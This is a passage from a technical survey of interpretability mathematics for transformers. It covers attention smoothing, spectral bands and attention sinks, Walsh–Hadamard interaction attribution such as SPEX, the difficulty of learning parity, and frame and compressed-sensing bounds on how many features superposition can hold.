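These observations are correlations, but Urrutia and colleagues also controlled which frequencies a one-head transformer could use. It did badly on a positional task without fairly high frequencies and on a symbolic task without low ones. *AdaRoPE* (2026) likewise finds that the useful frequencies depend on how far back a head attends, and that a one-layer transformer is more accurate when it learns its own frequencies. The frequencies in rotary encoding describe how an attention score varies with the distance between two tokens. They don't split the activations into bands, so rotary encoding isn't a filter bank.

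### Attention as a low-pass filter

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, which smooths out differences between them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every attention matrix is a low-pass filter, regardless of how the model computes the scores. The weights for each token are positive and sum to 1, so attention leaves a constant sequence unchanged, and repeated averaging shrinks any variation across tokens.

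If an attention layer replaces each of two tokens with 0.8 of itself plus 0.2 of the other, their average stays the same and their difference shrinks to 60% of its original size. After five such layers, 8% of the difference is left. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) describes this process in vision transformers, where tokens become so similar that attention no longer captures useful relations between them.

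Here, "low frequency" means the average over all tokens and "high frequency" means everything else, so the split does not depend on token order. The theorem also gives little information about how quickly a single head smooths. For example, a nearly perfect previous-token head shifts the sequence by one position and preserves almost all of its high frequencies.

A full transformer also has a residual stream and MLP layers, which can keep tokens distinct. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) cites a later finding that transformers are not inherently low-pass filters and the smoothing depends on the eigenvalues of their attention layers. The theorem is correct about the averaging step, but it doesn't imply that deep language models lose fast-changing information.

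### Bands of singular directions

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) applies filters to directions in the residual stream. The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the scores for the next token. Cancedda divided them into 20 equal bands, or 256 directions each in Llama 2 13B. If the columns of $V$ are the directions to keep, multiplying an activation vector by $VV^\top$ removes its components along the others. The last band, which has the smallest singular values, barely affects the next-token scores directly, and Cancedda calls its contents dark signals.

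Removing this band can hurt predictions. When Cancedda filtered the output of one early MLP layer in the 13B model, the prediction error stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. This is because the filter disrupted the attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to copy, so models learn to put the excess on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. The early MLP layer writes a very large dark vector at that token, and this vector attracts the attention.

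Two experiments tied the damage to this token. In one, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. This disturbed every token except the first, whose vector is the same in every text, and restoring the last band no longer brought a sudden improvement. In the other, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and restoring the last band again brought a sudden improvement. When the filter kept the last band, removing a quarter of the model's directions after layer 12 raised the error only from 2.47 to 2.74. Without the sink, generated text often became repetitive, perhaps because the heads copied too much from earlier tokens.

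These bands come from singular values, so they have no frequency, and reordering the vocabulary leaves them unchanged. A late band holds directions with little direct effect on the output, unlike a "low" band in the DCT, which holds slow changes. The boundaries between the middle bands mean little, because the singular values there are close together and small changes to the matrix could mix their directions. The last band is better defined because the singular values drop at the end.

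### Fixed scales and uneven text

Wavelets handle non-stationary signals better than Fourier waves do, but a downsampled wavelet transform divides the signal into blocks at fixed positions. Shifting the half-and-half step one place to the right, to 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, increases the number of Haar coefficients needed from two to six, while the power spectrum doesn't change. Sentences don't start at multiples of eight tokens, so a fixed grid would often split a phrase between blocks. Keeping every filter output instead of every second one avoids this dependence on position, but it produces more coefficients than tokens.

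Tokens are also an uneven unit of measurement. A tokeniser may give a common word one token and a rare word four, and a single "not" can change the meaning of a sentence more than the next ten words. The learned filters agree closely across languages, which suggests that broad bands tolerate some of this unevenness, but it doesn't justify treating a period of 30 tokens as a clause. Temporal Feature Analysis avoids fixed scales by learning what to predict from the context, whereas a persistent feature keeps the same decay rate in a short email and a long contract.

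Wavelets along the token axis are still mostly a proposal, and Tamkin and colleagues left them for future work. *Learnable Multi-Scale Wavelet Transformer* (Kiruluta, Burity and Williams, 2025) replaced attention with a Haar transform and reported competitive results on English–German translation, but it offers a new architecture, not a tool for analysing existing networks. It also learns the four weights in the sums and differences, so the original Haar formulas no longer reconstruct the input exactly. With weights $\alpha, \beta$ for the sum and $\gamma, \delta$ for the difference, a pair of values is recoverable only if $\alpha\delta \ne \beta\gamma$, which training doesn't enforce.

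## Fourier analysis over on/off variables: interactions between parts

The transforms described so far run along an axis, such as the numbers from 0 to 999 or the tokens of a passage. Another branch of Fourier analysis applies to a set of on/off switches, with no axis needed. The switches can be the words of a prompt, which a researcher can keep or mask, or a model's attention heads, which can be left running or set to zero. The transform describes how the model's output depends on the combination of switches that are on.

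### The Walsh–Hadamard transform

Let $m$ be one setting of $n$ switches and $f(m)$ the model's output for it. For each subset $T$ of the switches, the parity term $\chi_T(m)$ is $+1$ if an even number of the switches in $T$ are on, and $-1$ if an odd number are. The Walsh–Hadamard transform writes $f$ as a weighted sum of these terms:

$$f(m) = \sum_T F(T)\,\chi_T(m), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_m f(m)\,\chi_T(m).$$

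There are $2^n$ subsets and $2^n$ settings, so this is another change of basis. The number of switches in $T$, called the degree, corresponds to frequency, because a term with many switches changes sign when any one of them flips.

The only repetition involved is that flipping a switch twice always restores it. The switches can be numbered in any order, because renumbering them only renames the subsets.

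The functions AND and XOR illustrate what the coefficients mean. AND outputs 1 only if both switches are on, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is on.

| Subset $T$ | $F(T)$ for AND | $F(T)$ for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First switch | −1/4 | 0 |
| Second switch | −1/4 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | −1/2 |

Turning on switch $i$ changes the output by an average of $-2F(\{i\})$ over the settings of the other switches. This main effect is 1/2 for AND, because the switch matters only when the other one is on. For XOR it is 0, because the switch raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. A method that scores switches one at a time by this average would give both XOR inputs a score of 0, although together they determine the output.

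### Finding the few terms that matter

A prompt of 100 words has $2^{100}$ subsets, and even if we count only those with up to five words, there are about 79 million. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small subsets.

Their method uses aliasing on purpose. They choose 256 masks in a pattern that combines all the coefficients into 256 sums, much as sparse sampling merges different frequencies. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. To find out which subset that coefficient belongs to, they flip a chosen group of switches in every mask and run the model again. The sum changes sign if the subset and the group share an odd number of members, so each repetition settles one yes/no question about the subset.

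Suppose there are eight words, numbered 0 to 7, and a sum contains the coefficient of a single word. To identify the word, we can flip words 4 to 7, then words 2, 3, 6 and 7, then words 1, 3, 5 and 7, and write 1 if the sum changes sign and 0 if it doesn't. If the sign changes the first two times but not the third, the result is 110, which is binary for 6, so the coefficient belongs to word 6. When the subset has several words, the result mixes their binary digits, and more flips are needed to separate them. SPEX chooses which words to flip using a BCH code, a scheme for correcting errors in digital messages. About $5\log_2 n$ flips are enough for subsets of up to five of the $n$ words.

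The method folds the coefficients into sums in three ways. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the other sums that include it, which may leave another coefficient alone in its sum. At the main setting, explaining the model's response to a single prompt takes 31,488 model calls for 93 to 215 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs.

### How well the sums predict a model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews by masking words and recording a classifier's logit for "positive". They also tested it on two question-answering datasets, masking sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP, and measured how likely a small Llama model was to repeat its original answer. They replaced all masked text with a placeholder for an unknown word.

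Faithfulness here is the $R^2$ between the predicted and actual outputs on 10,000 random masks. The table compares SPEX with three alternatives. Banzhaf values are the main effects defined above. Shapley values divide the difference between the full and the fully masked output among the inputs, by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Faith-Banzhaf fits a coefficient for every subset up to a chosen size, so it quickly becomes too slow.

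| Task | Inputs | SPEX | Banzhaf | Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 (pairs) |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (up to four) |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 (pairs) |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | too slow |

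The comparison with Shapley values is not very informative because, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, they are meant to add up to the unmasked output, not to predict the output under random masks. Banzhaf values are the fairer baseline, and SPEX's advantage over them ranges from large for short inputs to slight for long DROP passages. Fitting every small subset does about as well as SPEX where it is feasible, so the main benefit of SPEX is that it works on long inputs.

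### Hierarchy and fewer model calls

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by exploiting a pattern in the coefficients SPEX had found. When a subset had a large coefficient, the subsets made by removing one member usually did too. This held for more than 80% of such smaller subsets on 20 examples each of review classification and image captioning.

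ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees to the outputs. A decision tree splits on one switch at a time, so it builds large interactions from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Walsh–Hadamard transform exactly, without further model calls, and about 200 coefficients preserve nearly all of the trees' accuracy. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15–25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero and ignores interactions.

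The hierarchy may be weaker evidence about language models than it seems. An AND of $d$ switches has the coefficient $(-1)^{|T|}/2^d$ for every subset $T$, so a single five-word AND produces 32 coefficients of equal magnitude and a perfect hierarchy. We would therefore expect the same pattern if the model responded to a few word combinations and had no separate interactions among fewer words.

XOR is the opposite case. It has no main effects, so a first split on either switch does not improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by testing trees on an artificial function made of ten random five-way parities.

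### Switching off attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They took three adjacent layers at a time (96 heads), switched off random sets of heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Testing 5,000 random sets for each group of layers took about two and a half hours on one processor.

They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. At the early, middle and late layers they tested, it was more accurate with these heads than with heads chosen by LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

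Part of that within-layer effect comes from the procedure. To compensate for the missing heads, the researchers scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer, so each head's contribution depended on how many others were on. But they did this in every group of layers, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth. The experiment shows only which heads matter together for one exam subject. Butler and colleagues call the method a precursor and complement to work on mechanisms, which would have to explain how the heads combine.

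### Why parity is hard for transformers

SPEX relies on the large coefficients having low degree, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this of transformers. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of switches that would change the answer if flipped on their own. For a function with outputs $\pm1$, the average over all inputs is

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \sum_T |T|\,F(T)^2.$$

The majority vote of three switches has coefficients of size 1/2 for each single switch and for all three together, so its average sensitivity is $3\cdot\tfrac14 + 3\cdot\tfrac14 = 1.5$. Counting gives the same value, because six of the eight inputs are split two to one, and in each of those, flipping either of the two switches in the majority changes the result. Over $n$ switches, majority has an average sensitivity of about $\sqrt n$. PARITY, which depends on whether the number of ones is even, has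 the maximum, $n$.

Transformers struggle to learn PARITY, although researchers have built some by hand that compute it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why PARITY is hard to learn. Attention averages over tokens, so changing one bit among $n$ usually changes the average by only about $1/n$, and the network has to magnify that small difference into a different answer. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, can do this by dividing by a very small number, but that also magnifies the effect of small changes to the weights.

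Their theorem gives a lower bound on the mean squared change in a transformer's output when its weights move by a small random amount. For outputs of $\pm1$, as the inputs become very long, the bound is about $\mathrm{as}(f)/n$, minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. It is close to 0 for majority. For PARITY it is close to 1 however small the movement, so training would have to find an extremely narrow minimum to learn PARITY. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the minima became sharper with length for PARITY but hardly changed for majority.

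Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model outputs a running parity, each step combines two bits, the next input and the previous result. Hahn and Rofin found little sharpness in this version even at a length of about 300. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of $k$ chosen bits in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate results.

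### What later work changed

Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to very long inputs and describes the shape of the loss, but not the path training takes. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity grows little faster than $\sqrt n$, so one layer can't compute PARITY. Two layers are enough under idealised assumptions. They also built a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalisation, so the obstacle for deeper networks is learning PARITY rather than representing it.

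Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied the full distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They proved that for long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. PARITY has no such inputs, but neither does the function that returns the first bit, whose average sensitivity is only 1. Their result therefore rules out learning some functions that transformers do learn at moderate lengths.

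*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) provides evidence on both points. Small transformers learned the parity of a few fixed positions, but at each input length of 64 or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded. On full PARITY, they failed even with 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, reaching 50–59% accuracy on the training examples. Altabaa and colleagues consider sensitivity the closest of seven theories to the real cause. But a theorem about very long inputs doesn't explain a failure at 8 bits, and Hahn and Rofin did get some transformers to fit PARITY at 25 bits, so the training set-up must matter too. The theory predicted the outcome for six of the nine tasks it covers, and in the other three the transformers failed even though the task had low sensitivity.

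Sparsity alone doesn't make a function easy to learn. PARITY has a single non-constant coefficient, so it is as sparse as possible. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives a bound on test error in which one main term grows with the number of coefficients times the cube of the degree. The bound assumes that training finds a solution at least as flat as one constructed in the paper, with weights at least as small. For PARITY, the bound grows exponentially with input length when the model uses no intermediate steps, and linearly when it uses them.

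### Masks, parities and short answers

A random mask removes about half the inputs, leaving text unlike anything the model normally reads. With 100 words, the chance that a random mask keeps at least 90 is about one in $10^{17}$. A high $R^2$ over random masks is therefore weak evidence about small edits to the original text. Kang and colleagues have some evidence closer to the original. Removing the inputs that SPEX ranked as most important changed the model's output on the full prompt more than removing those ranked highest by methods that ignore interactions. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

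They also gave Llama 3.2 3B an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The problem's last sentence is a remark about not having stretched, which is a reason to give the right answer, but SPEX indicated that many of the sentence's words pushed the model towards the wrong one. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

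A parity term has no natural meaning for a reader. "An even number of these five words are present" is not a concept anyone would use to explain a review. Kang and colleagues' answer is to do the search with parities and translate the result. The weight of an AND term for the subset $S$ is

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

They don't search for AND terms directly because those terms aren't orthogonal, so noise in the model's output grows. For five words, the factor $(-2)^{|S|}$ multiplies the size of any error in the parity coefficients by 32. Converting between parity and AND terms also changes how many terms a function needs. A five-word AND needs 32 parity terms but one AND term, while a five-word parity needs two parity terms, including the constant, but 31 AND terms.

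Researchers have to check for each task whether a model's output is sparse in this basis. SPEX returned an average of 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, fewer than the number of words, but it is designed to return few, so the test is how much of the variance they explain ($R^2$). On DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variance unexplained. Both papers warn that their methods can fail when the structure they assume is missing.

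The evidence also comes from classifiers and models told to answer briefly, which have little room for intermediate steps. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks with up to 128 inputs, and PARITY was not among the exceptions they list. The parity of 128 bits depends on all of them at once. Apart from the constant, every coefficient for a smaller subset is zero, so a search limited to about five inputs at a time would not detect this dependence.

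## Frames and compressed sensing: how many features a layer can hold

SPEX can pick out a few large coefficients among millions because nearly all the others are close to zero. Compressed sensing is the general theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. It applies to a layer if we treat the activation vector as the measurements and the feature values as the unknown sparse vector:

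$$h = Wx = \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j w_j .$$

Here $W$ has $d$ rows and $n > d$ columns. Column $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $x_j is its value, and at most $k$ of the values are non-zero on any input. The model requires no axis and no repetition, so it applies equally to a weekday and to a topic that appears once in a million documents.

The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$. If the directions have length 1, the result is

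$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle ,$$

where the sum is the interference from other active features.

### Tight frames and the Welch bound

The columns of $W$ form a frame if they span the space. The frame is tight if $WW^\top = A\,I$ for some number $A$, which means the columns cover the space evenly. Any vector $h$ is then easy to rebuild from its inner products with the columns $w_i$, $h = \frac1A\sum_i \langle h, w_i\rangle w_i$, as with perpendicular axes. If the columns have length 1, $A = n/d$.

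Coherence, $\mu$, is the largest absolute inner product between two different directions. It can't be smaller than the Welch bound:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} .$$

The reason is that the $n\times n$ matrix of all inner products, $W^\top W$, has a diagonal that sums to $n$ and a rank of at most $d$, so its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/d$. The $n$ diagonal entries are all 1, so the mean squared overlap across the other $n(n-1)$ entries is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. The largest overlap is at least the square root of that mean. Every tight frame of unit vectors reaches the lower bound on the mean, but only an equiangular tight frame, where all the overlaps have the same size, reaches the lower bound on the maximum.

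*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue point in directions 120° apart, so every pair has an inner product of −1/2. Its magnitude equals the Welch bound for $n=3$ and $d=2$, so no three directions in a plane have a smaller maximum overlap. But the three vectors add up to zero, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same $h$. If we allow at most two colours at a time, each $h$ comes from only one mixture.

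Five directions in the shape of a regular pentagon also form a tight frame, with $A = 5/2$. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The coherence is therefore 0.81, well above the Welch bound of 0.61. Still, no five directions in a plane can have a lower coherence, because the lines through these five are evenly spaced, 36° apart.

Coherence ignores the signs of overlaps, which matter a great deal in a network with ReLU. If feature values are never negative and only one feature is on, with value 1, the five readings in the pentagon are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. Reversing two of the pentagon's directions so that all five fan out over 144° keeps the frame tight and the coherence at 0.81, but makes some of the large overlaps positive. Removing these overlaps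 requires subtracting 0.81, which leaves only 0.19 of the signal.

### The shapes in toy models

The 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues rebuild $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ and learn $W$ and $b$ by minimising the squared error. Besides the opposite pairs and the pentagon, the trained directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

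$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}.$$

A feature with a direction perpendicular to all others has a share of 1. The shares can't add up to more than $d$.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Coherence | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
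| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Square antiprism (tight) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Elhage and colleagues considered their catalogue of shapes tentative. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use frame theory to explain the shapes in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, varying the width from 16 to 512 and the sparsity from 0 to 99%. In nearly all of them, the features' shares added up to almost exactly the width.

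Their explanation uses the frame operator $F = WW^\top$ and the leverage $\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$, which measures how hard it is to replace direction $i$ with a combination of the others. The leverages add up to $d$, and a feature's share is never larger than its leverage. If the shares also add up to $d$, each feature's share must equal its leverage, which happens only when $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $F$. The features then split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group is a tight frame in its own subspace.

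For example, Ivanov and colleagues put "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle and "heads" and "tails" at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line. Each feature in the triangle has a share of 2/3 and each feature on the line has a share of 1/2, so the shares sum to 3, the number of dimensions.

However, the eigenvalues don't determine the shape. The pentagon and the fan have the same $F$, and Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame determines the shape only for triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues. In the sparsest toy models, some features also spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have checked only in toy models that the shares fill the width, so the result doesn't yet describe language models.

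Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much a network gains by overlapping its features, using an autoencoder variant with an odd power, $t^m$, in place of ReLU. If the layer has width $d$ and each feature is active with probability $p$, perpendicular directions can reduce the squared error by an amount of order $pd$. A purely linear network can't do better, even with overlapping directions. With $m=3$, overlapping directions can achieve a reduction of order $pd^3$, provided that there are more than $d^3$ features and each is active on fewer than about one input in $d^3$. For a width of 10, that is a hundred times the reduction from perpendicular directions, up to constants. For features that are active more often, the upper and lower bounds diverge, so the size of the gain is unknown.

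### What each decoder can recover

The number of features a layer can hold depends on both the directions and the decoder, the procedure that turns $h$ back into feature values.

The strongest practical decoder in compressed sensing searches for a sparse explanation. Among all vectors $x'$ with $Wx' = h$, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The standard condition for success is the restricted isometry property, which holds with constant $\delta_s$ if

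$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|^2 \le \|Wz\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, $W$ roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below $\sqrt2 - 1$, the search recovers every $k$-sparse $x$ exactly, and small errors in $h$ cause only small errors in the answer. The condition involves $2k$ because the difference between two $k$-sparse vectors can have $2k$ non-zero entries, and $W$ must not shrink that difference to zero.

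Random matrices satisfy the condition with high probability once the width is of order $k\log(n/k)$. Nobody knows an efficient way to check it for a particular large matrix. The coherence $\mu$ is easy to compute but gives a weaker guarantee: the search succeeds for every $x$ with fewer than $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$ active features.

A network's next layer doesn't run such a search before using a feature. Each of its neurons takes one inner product with $h$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish linear representation, where $h = Wx$, from linear accessibility, where a fixed matrix $B$ reads every feature to within $\varepsilon$:

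$$\big|(B^\top W x)_i - x_i\big| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } k\text{-sparse } x \text{ with entries between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

They proved that this requires a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac nk$, and that $k^2\log n$ is enough. The required width still grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but almost quadratically with the number active at once.

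The upper bound comes from choosing random directions with coherence below $\varepsilon/k$, so that the $k$ active features together disturb a reading by at most $\varepsilon$. A width of order $\log n/(\varepsilon/k)^2$ is enough for this.

The lower bound comes from the matrix $B^\top W$, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the response of readout $i$ to feature $j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most $d$. If $d$ is too small, a known theorem about such matrices implies that every large enough subset of the features contains a pair whose off-diagonal entry is large. A theorem about graphs then implies that some readout responds noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates the $k$ corresponding features causes an error of more than $\varepsilon$ in that readout.

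The proof doesn't require the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy" directions that overlap. The cat readout is perpendicular to "happy" and the happy readout is perpendicular to "cat", so both readouts are perfect. They also construct a layer where all the feature directions are nearly parallel and one linear readout still works, though this needs long vectors. A high cosine similarity between two features is therefore not proof that a network confuses them.

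Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't improve the worst case. For on/off features, a ReLU that is positive exactly when the feature is on amounts to a threshold on a linear score, and the lower bound also applies to thresholds. But a ReLU can help a lot on average. For the earlier code $h = f_1 - f_2$, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, a ReLU readout explains 99% of the variance.

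### Typical inputs and worst cases

The quadratic bound allows for an input that activates exactly the features that interfere most. Such an input may never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one input fixed in advance and draws the directions at random. Interfering contributions then partly cancel, and their sum grows like $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt d$. Without noise, all the readings are within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

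$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

The width is now linear in $k$, even for a plain linear readout.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar contrast for $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$ and on/off features, where success means that exactly the right outputs are positive. If $W$ is a tight frame with low coherence and each feature is on independently, the readout usually succeeds with up to order $d/\log n$ active features. If the readout has to succeed on every input, an equiangular tight frame can handle only order $\sqrt d$. In one of their examples, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, all the overlaps have size 1/7. The worst-case theorem covers three active features, but the readout also recovers one input with six.

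These formulas hide constants, so it helps to put in numbers. Take a layer with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $n = 65{,}536$ features. The Welch bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{61{,}440}{4{,}096 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.0151,$$

so $1/\mu$ is at most 66.1, and the classical coherence guarantee for the sparse search covers at most 33 active features. The formula that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for the ReLU readout of an equiangular tight frame also gives 33. (No real equiangular tight frame has exactly these dimensions, so 33 is slightly optimistic.) The table adds what the published constants give for the other cases.

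| Directions and readout | Inputs covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Equiangular tight frame, ReLU | every input | 33 |
| Random Gaussian, ReLU | every input, for 90% of draws of $W$ | at least 3 |
| Tight frame at the Welch bound, ReLU | random inputs, 90% of the time | 26 on average |
| Random, linear with threshold ½ | one fixed input, for 90% of draws of $W$ | 36 |

For random directions, the guarantee for a typical input is about twelve times as large as the one for every input. For the ideal frame, the typical-case theorem guarantees less than the worst-case theorem, so its constants must be loose. The expression $d/\log n$ equals 369 here, but the theorem divides it by at least 8, and its guarantee exceeds the worst-case one only above a width of about 6,000. "Order $d/\log n$" therefore doesn't mean several hundred features in a layer of this size. A sparse search might recover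 that many, but a single neuron in the next layer can't perform such a search.

### A trained matrix is not a measurement matrix

An engineer who builds a compressed-sensing camera chooses $W$, usually at random, and knows every entry. An interpretability researcher has only samples of $h$, and doesn't know the features, their number or their directions. Learning a dictionary from the samples is a separate problem with its own conditions. Even if the researcher knew the directions, they couldn't verify the restricted isometry property, and there is no reason to assume that training produces it.

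Training also breaks the independence between directions and inputs that the typical-case theorems rely on. Vompa's theorem requires feature values to be independent of the directions, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that features switch on independently of one another. But "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and a network can give them similar directions so that each strengthens the reading of the other. Vompa points out that this makes "Christmas in July" harder to read. The guarantee for a typical input doesn't cover such an unusual combination.

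Overlap between related features may also be useful in itself. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where two unrelated topics share a dimension to save space, from structural interference, where weekdays share a plane because their order matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks using the curve formed by its overlapping character-count features, even though those features are a poor code by the standard of coherence. Compressed sensing treats all overlap as harmful, an assumption that suits a set of rare, unrelated topics much better than a quantity with neighbouring values.

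### Storing features and computing with them

A network has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog", whereas a camera only has to preserve an image. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) showed that computing features requires a much larger network than storing them. In the paper's task, a network receives sparse on/off inputs and a list of $m'$ pairs of those inputs, and has to output the AND of each pair in the listed order.

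If only a few of the $m'$ outputs are on at once, a layer can store them with a width of order $\log m'$. Computing them takes more width because the weights have to specify which output computes which AND. The ANDs can be assigned to outputs in $m'!$ ways, and distinguishing these takes about $m'\log m'$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $d$ has about $d^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, $d$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one bit per weight can compute at most just under a million ANDs, while the number of features the layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

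Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that performs the task without errors using order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. However, the bound applies to a design that must handle every possible list, and a particular function may need far fewer weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storage and computation that models face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible.

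Hänni and colleagues (2024) studied the fixed task of computing all pairwise ANDs of $n$ features. Each neuron in their construction receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to two features reads out their AND. Shi and colleagues note that the guaranteed width grows as the eighth power of $\log n$, which for a million features is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ before any constants, so the guarantee has no practical value at that size. The construction also shows that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND linearly readable, so finding an AND with a probe in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned to compute it.

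Whether training finds such solutions is disputed. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's residual connection and fixed random embedding had effectively changed the target to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ mixes the features linearly. The advantage disappeared when $M$ was set to zero.

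In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing term and changed the loss instead. Under squared error, the network still computed half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

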